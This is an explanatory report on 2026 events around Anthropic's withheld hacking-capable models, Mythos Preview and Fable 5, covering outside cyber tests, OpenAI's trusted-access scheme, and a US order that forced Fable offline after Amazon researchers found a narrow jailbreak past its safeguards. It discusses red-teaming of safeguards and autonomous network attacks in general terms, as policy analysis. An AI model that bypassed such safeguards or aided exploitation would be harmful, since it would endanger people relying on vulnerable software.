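Dean Ball, who had co-written the proposal to regulate large developers as organisations, agreed with much of this assessment of the risks. In December 2025 he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that some form of superintelligence was very likely within twenty years, and that he took the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously. But he still thought it was too early for most regulation. He argued that nobody yet knew enough about how the technology would work or who would profit from it, so early rules might address the wrong problem and be hard to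 undo. For instance, legislators worried about rogue AI might give a few companies or agencies so much control that concentrated power became the greater danger.

Ball did not apply this to every rule. He opposed SB 1047, but after seeing how much the models had improved, he supported SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. He favoured measures that people would be unlikely to regret whatever AI turned out to be. This position is similar to that of *Radical Optionality* and of Narayanan and Kapoor, although he expects far more from the technology than they do.

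Ball had also worked in the White House for several months in 2025, where he was the main drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published on 23 July. The plan encouraged open-weight models on the grounds that start-ups could build on them without depending on a large company, businesses and agencies could use them without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and academic research relied on them. It also treated them as geostrategically valuable, because models adopted worldwide could set global standards, and the administration wanted those models to be American. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish weights.

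The plan did include some preparation. Government experts would test leading models for national security risks, and laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner and Greenblatt had all favoured measures of this kind. But the plan set no capability threshold above which the government would ask a developer to keep its weights private. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, objected that Washington had embraced the strategic value of open models but did little to address their risks. On 5 August, thirteen days after the plan appeared, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

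## April and May 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested alongside gpt-oss could complete an exercise in a simulated computer network without hints. Eight months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

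### The announcement

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who worked on the tests at Anthropic, describe a simple search method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy discarded reports that were wrong or trivial. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

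The larger advance was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. It turned flaws it had found in Firefox into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks had worried them most.

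Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, other companies that make their models better at programming should expect similar results, whether or not they want a model that can hack.

The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls it Anthropic's most capable model so far. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to release the model largely because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic wanted to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, after developing safeguards that could block the most dangerous output and trying them on a less capable model.

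Outsiders could check few of these claims in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April.

Anthropic called the gated release Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic chose them because their systems make up a large part of what attackers can target. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries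 and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and that for most it could affect more than 100 million people.

### More flaws than people could fix

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update on *Project Glasswing* that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Most partners had not published details, but Anthropic gave a breakdown for more than 1,000 open-source projects it had scanned itself.

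| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed reports described real flaws, but more than a third of all assessed reports were either false or described flaws less severe than the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. They had patched 6% of the reported flaws of all severities (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* to a security mailing list.

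Anthropic gave three explanations: many reports were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people who verify and patch flaws were overloaded. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it, write a report and design a patch. In open-source projects, that person is often a volunteer. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

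A backlog of known, unrepaired flaws is a strong reason to keep the model away from attackers. It also weakens the claim that every defender needs Mythos immediately, because many had too few people to make repairs, and weaker models could already find more flaws than those people could handle. But access to a model can also help with repairs. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Most were in the companies' own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to fix them.

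### Tests by outsiders

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published the first detailed outside test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

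The network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

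In May, the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, while some early tests used a weaker version from earlier in development. Some of the first comparisons therefore understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic was withholding.

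Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, was about 3 months ahead.

The evidence of an advance in finding flaws was weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had given its partners a lot of free computing for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools he had used before.

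### What small models could find

The security company AISLE tried to show that much of the capability was already widespread. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small or cheap models a short piece of code from the operating system FreeBSD that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, explained what the code did, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models fully explained it, although the question hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved.

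These tests show that a small model can recognise some serious flaws once somebody has found the right piece of code, but not that it could search a whole program and find them unaided. Most code has no serious flaw, so a useful tool must also recognise sound code. When Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code, most still reported a flaw, and only one model gave the right answer in all three runs.

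As with the detectors for GPT-2's text, false alarms far outnumber real finds when most of the material is sound. If five of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, a model that catches all five but wrongly flags a tenth of the others will produce about 1,000 warnings, and a person may have to check every one. A model that can write exploits can do much of that checking itself, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

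Fort acknowledged most of these limits. He argued that the system around the model matters more than the model, because a good system can choose which code to examine and discard false alarms. AISLE sells such a system, but it also has better evidence than the small-model tests. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Fort said AISLE had found six more flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had scanned it and Stenberg's team had made repairs. AISLE had to find those flaws without knowing where they were. The result supports his claim about the surrounding system, though it does not show that a small model could have done the work.

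Other attempts to reproduce the findings had mixed results. According to the LessWrong essay, the security firm Semgrep gave several models the relevant files without hints, and none correctly identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. But Semgrep's own conclusions in *Needles and haystacks* describe Opus and the open model Qwen 3.6 as each succeeding where the other failed. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security explains that it divided the code into chunks for two public models to review. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

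Public models could therefore already find some of the flaws, especially with expert help. This weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview because it can find flaws, but does much less to weaken the case based on its ability to exploit them. AISLE asked its models how an attack might work but never had them build one. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that the firm Calif.io had used Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw on 29 March, before the Mythos announcement. But FreeBSD had published a patch on 26 March, which showed where the flaw was.

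Some sceptics thought the restricted release was marketing. Stenberg called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and Schneier also dismissed it as marketing, citing AISLE's tests. The LessWrong essay reports that Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE. Anthropic did gain publicity, and the restricted release could still earn money because Anthropic planned to charge partners once their credits ran out. But a company can profit from a true claim. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish, but the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI tested the model's ability, and both found a substantial advance.

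### The head-start argument

Anthropic argues for a gated release because it expects other developers to build equally capable models soon, and some may release them without adequate safeguards. Attackers could then use those models to search the world's most important software for flaws. If the software's makers search first with a model of the same quality, they can fix many of those flaws before attackers find them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, because defenders can catch mistakes before publishing new code. But they worry that attackers could have the advantage until then.

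Supporters of either framing can accept this argument. Whether it holds depends on how long the delay lasts, how quickly people make and install fixes, and whether access to the model stays limited to its intended users.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but it could control only its own releases. Past experience was also becoming a poor guide. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend.

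The earlier invented program of 100 flaws shows the effect of repairs most clearly in the case where each side independently finds 90%. This time, defenders search first with Mythos Preview, and attackers get an equally good model later. The table shows how many flaws the attackers could still use.

| Share of defenders' findings repaired and installed before attackers catch up | Flaws attackers can use |
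|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 14%, the share of reported serious flaws patched by 22 May | 79 |
| 75% | 29 |
| All | 9 |

At the share of flaws patched in May, the head start would have removed only 11 of the 90 flaws. A longer delay could achieve more, since Anthropic expected more patches to follow. But the comparison overstates the benefit of the head start, because Anthropic's figure counts patches that maintainers have written, while the table counts only repairs that owners have installed.

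Publishing a patch also endangers anyone who is slow to install it, because an attacker can study the change to find the original flaw. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits on its own from a public notice of a flaw and the code that fixed it. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while a skilled researcher would once have needed days or weeks. Once attackers have a model that can do this, a hospital that installs patches a month late could be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. The hospital benefits from the head start only if it has enough time to install the patch.

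The argument also assumes that Anthropic can control who uses the model. By 29 April there were reports of unauthorised access involving an outside vendor, according to SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic had not named the vendor, explained the failure, or said whether anyone had obtained anything beyond access. This is less serious than theft of the model's weights, but an intruder could still use the model to find valuable software flaws before Anthropic cut off access.

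Adding partners makes this harder to prevent. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider gain access, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic required the organisations that joined in June to meet its security standards first. Giving more organisations early access protects more software, but even with those standards it gives attackers more ways to reach the model.

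### OpenAI's alternative

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies. But a week later, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, using published criteria and automated checks. Willison (2026) explained in a blog post that individuals could verify themselves with a photograph of a government ID.

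The programme has several levels. Verified users get existing models that refuse fewer security-related requests. Those who provide further proof that they are defenders can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave this model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the first participants. All five were also launch partners in Glasswing.

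The two companies therefore agreed that they should restrict their most permissive hacking tools, but disagreed about how outsiders should qualify for access. Anthropic chose organisations by the importance of their software, while OpenAI let people apply and tried to judge whether they were trustworthy. OpenAI's approach is better for a small company or an independent researcher whom Anthropic wouldn't think to invite. But an identity document reveals little about what someone plans to do, so OpenAI also needs to monitor how people use the model. It warned that it might limit access for customers who don't let it keep records of their requests.

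OpenAI was also opening access to a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that was less capable than Mythos Preview. It believed its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and it expected versions of those safeguards to work for more powerful ones, but it still wanted tighter limits on models trained to be more permissive. Wider access to GPT-5.4-Cyber is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could safely have offered the same access to Mythos Preview.

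Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach over the following months. In August, it made the successor model, Mythos 5, available through its code-scanning product, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a verification programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

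### Private judgement and concentrated power

In Schneier on Security, Schneier objected that the original arrangement let one company decide which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. He argued that the company has limited staff and expertise and will miss things, and that if it overlooks a flaw in hospital software, patients who had no say will suffer. This objection would apply even if Mythos Preview were as dangerous as Anthropic believed.

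Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose. Releasing the model to everyone would also have been one company's decision, and its effects would have been harder to undo. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, and it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually run such projects. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly in April, but it doesn't address Schneier's demand for audits and disclosure. Outsiders could have reviewed how Anthropic chose its partners without access to the model.

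Critics of concentrated power worry about who benefits from restricting access to Mythos. Fort warned that exaggerating the model's importance could make a vital defensive capability available only through a single company's service. The first partners included some of the world's richest technology firms, which could secure their products before smaller competitors could. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations then had access to Mythos or were about to get it.

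Glasswing's benefits spread far beyond the 200 names on its list of partners, because some of those partners maintain shared software, and a repair to Linux or Firefox protects everyone who installs it. Such repairs don't help an organisation with flaws in software that only it uses. A regional hospital with an old, custom-built records system, for example, would need someone to scan that system specifically.

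Anthropic's own position is harder to defend on these grounds. In May it knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, and it had thousands of unchecked candidates and the best available tool for exploiting them. Publishing the model would not have solved this, because criminals would have gained the same capability. But the more dangerous a model is, the stronger the case for outside supervision of the company that keeps it, so precautionary reasoning supports oversight of Anthropic as well as restrictions on everyone else.

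### Ball's warning against denial and panic

Dean Ball, who had drafted the Trump administration's AI plan, thought governments might be a worse place to concentrate this power. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, published in early May, he argued that officials should neither deny the danger nor overreact to it. He thought the marketing argument was already out of date. He also rejected the idea that the uneventful release of GPT-5.5 showed Mythos to be harmless, because Mythos still seemed better at finding unknown flaws. Even if it wasn't, he argued, American companies would soon train a model that was.

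Ball's argument against overreaction is about incentives. Software companies nearly always want to fix flaws in their products, but governments sometimes keep flaws secret for spying or attacks. That makes governments the only fully legitimate actors with a reason to want insecure software. A government that controlled access to Mythos could use it to find flaws and leave them unfixed. Wider access for software companies might expose flaws that American agencies had been hiding, and Ball would happily accept that loss of offensive power for safer software.

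He still accepted that such models should not be released to the public as soon as training ends. He proposed that government testers define an unacceptable level of risk from a model's ability to find flaws, and test each model with and without its safeguards. The threshold could never be lower than the ability of the world's best open-weight model, since withholding a weaker model would achieve little. The rule therefore includes a marginal-risk test, with the weakness that the baseline shifts as open-weight models improve.

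Ball doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could do this alone with a budget below $10 million. He wanted licensed private organisations to do much of the checking under public supervision, partly to stop politicians from using release decisions against companies they disliked.

The arrangement in May was much less formal. According to Ball, Anthropic had asked the White House for permission to give Mythos to a somewhat larger group of infrastructure providers, and the White House had refused without a formal process or any particular legal authority. He called this "basically a licensing regime". About four weeks later, Anthropic announced the expansion to 150 more organisations, which it said followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

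## June to August 2026: the US government enters release decisions

Through private talks with Anthropic in the spring of 2026, the White House influenced who could use Mythos Preview. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a formal role before the release of the most capable models but no power to block a release. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed signing a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

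### The June order and the comparison with medicines

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to decide, using classified tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Several agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and the developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

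The NSA's threshold determines only which models the government may ask to examine. The order sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer could formally still release a model that alarmed the testers.

Much of the order concerns defence. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Both measures address the shortage of repairs that Anthropic's partners had run into by May.

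Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had described something much stricter on 6 May. He said models that might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines in the United States. When Trump signed the order, his adviser David Sacks denied that it would become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system by executive order without an existing statute to rely on or a new law from Congress.

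Drug approval combines the two framings, although "proven safe" makes it sound purely precautionary. The company has to produce the evidence, and an unclear result keeps the drug off the market. But the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use rather than requiring proof that it is harmless, so it approves cancer drugs that make patients very ill.

Some dangers still appear only after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials also miss rare reactions. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

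The same arithmetic applies to a model's safeguards, with worse results. If testers try 3,000 times to get past them and always fail, the true success rate could still be 0.1%, and a million attempts by the public would then succeed about a thousand times. Attackers also look for weak points on purpose, and once one finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. An unchanged model can also become more useful to attackers if someone builds better software around it.

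Proof before release would therefore have to be provisional. Testers would first measure the model with its safeguards off, and the developer could release it if it fell below the threshold. Otherwise, the testers would attack the safeguards for a fixed period. If the safeguards held, the developer could release the model but would have to watch for misuse, report new weaknesses, and withdraw the model if a weakness was serious enough. Somebody would have to define "serious enough" in advance. The government had no such definition when it forced a model off the market ten days after Trump signed the order.

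### One model, released twice

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's system card for both versions, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about hacking, they sent it to Opus 4.8 instead. This was meant to give the public the new model's gains in programming and research, but only roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8.

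This is an attempt to satisfy both framings, and it depends on the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got just past this "safety margin" would usually reach only material that was not dangerous. The company kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

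Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour. It was more concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms joined Anthropic in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

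### The shutdown of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Fable's.

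The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either version, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

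CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both versions for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export rules to block Fable for Americans too. Stan (2026) writes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

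Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, so the public learned the government's reasons mainly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that developers would have to bring any model that did to the administration, so that it could first make sure its own security systems were strong enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and claimed that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Fortune (2026) listed reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access as another reason.

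Officials had already begun to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told the government about some 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If that is right, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

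It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so the model's danger depended on who those users were, and a way around Fable's safeguards was no evidence against Mythos 5.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor and already known, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic warned that requiring every developer to withdraw products over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as Amodei had proposed two days earlier, but through a transparent process created by statute.

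Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with the findings. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that models need to answer them if defenders are to keep up with attackers.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer probably receives no technology, because the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department could reply that people can train a rival model on a very large number of answers, a method known as distillation. But the order restricted foreigners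 from every country, and one rule the department cited for it concerns military intelligence in only a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June.

The choice of law affected the burden of proof. The Commerce Department can impose this type of export requirement by sending one company a confidential letter, so officials didn't have to publish their evidence or let Anthropic contest it first.

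### The terms of return

Officials reportedly at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider that impossible at present, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic's senior technical staff had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name.

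Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. In addition, the company made four commitments:

- It would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
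- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's public explanation was less specific. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

*Redeploying Fable 5* also reports a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement, that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried on the same task could also write that code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

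### Was one narrow jailbreak enough?

Anthropic applied the marginal-risk test, comparing what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce, and by that standard the jailbreak added nothing. Officials compared the model without its safeguards with other models, and saw that it was more dangerous than any of them. Both comparisons can be correct, because a jailbreak that produces nothing new still shows that the safeguards on a more dangerous model can be bypassed.

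How worrying a narrow jailbreak is depends on how often people find one in a model whose safeguards are sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials thought there was a 10% chance that Fable's safeguards were badly flawed, and that someone would find a narrow jailbreak within a week 95% of the time if they were flawed and 80% of the time if they were sound. Finding one would then raise the probability of a bad flaw from 10% to only about 12%. If people found narrow jailbreaks in sound safeguards just 20% of the time, it would rise to about 35%. Experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model is open to some form of jailbreak, which makes the first case more realistic. One narrow jailbreak was therefore weak evidence that a universal one was close.

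The answer also depends on the rule for withdrawing a product.

| Rule for withdrawal | Was Amazon's finding enough? |
|---|---|
| Any jailbreak at all | Yes, but the same rule would remove every leading model |
| A jailbreak that gives more help than other public models | No, according to Anthropic's tests |
| A universal jailbreak | No, since nobody had reported one |
| Any jailbreak, until someone checks how far it reaches | Yes, for as long as the check takes |

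The last rule provides the best precautionary defence of what the government did. Testers could try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can perform. Anthropic later reported that the technique exposed no such ability. A suspension of a few days for this testing would have been easy to reverse, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. An 18-day suspension is harder to defend, as is the initial demand for unbreakable safeguards, which no developer could meet.

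The government has published no evidence that the technique was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed. But most of the evidence that it was harmless comes from Anthropic, which wanted to put its product back on sale. The public also learned of the testing body's favourable opinion through the company.

Anthropic proposed to settle future cases by scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is again a test of marginal risk. The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the scores, which matters because a simple, widely known trick that reveals nothing new would score high on the last two criteria. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write the standard and have commercial interests in how strict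 it is, so a regulator would need its own testers to check the scores.

### Saxe and Baloo on who loses from restriction

Neither side in the argument about Fable counted what defenders lose when a model is withdrawn. Joshua Saxe, who has spent a long career in computer security, makes that loss his main subject in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He starts from the claim that attackers were already winning. When companies hire testers to break into their systems, the testers succeed alarmingly often. Defenders know about far more weaknesses than they have time to fix, and AI could supply the missing labour by finding flaws, correcting badly configured systems and eventually making repairs on its own. Attackers gain less from AI because they can generally get in already.

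Saxe would therefore give the leading models to as many kinds of defenders as possible, including students, hobbyists and junior engineers. He expects useful tools to come from a lot of experimentation outside the AI companies, as happened with fuzzing, where academics did the early work.

He argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should already have caused a surge in breaches. Many break-ins go unnoticed, but a large increase would show up somewhere, and he sees none. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence pointed that way.

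This is reasonable evidence about the models attackers could already use, but much weaker evidence about Mythos. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview since April, so the absence of a surge can't show what would have happened if everyone had been able to use it. Someone on the precautionary side could even credit the restrictions for the calm. In his essay on GLM-5.2, Saxe himself expects attackers to use open models to find zero-days in secret, and breach reports would be slow to reveal that harm.

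Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, reaches a similar conclusion in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, but she first sets out the best case for gating. The most skilled government hackers don't need a new model, so the danger comes from everyone else. A capable model can put years of expertise within a beginner's reach, allowing more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions would not stop a determined adversary, but they could raise costs, slow the spread of new techniques and buy time.

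She replies that security work can't be divided into attack and defence. To decide which flaw to fix first, a defender has to understand how an attacker would exploit each one, so a model that refuses to discuss exploits is also less useful for repairs. Large companies can make up for this with money and staff that small firms and public bodies don't have. She thinks the encryption controls of the 1990s mainly delayed defenders and that limits on AI could do the same.

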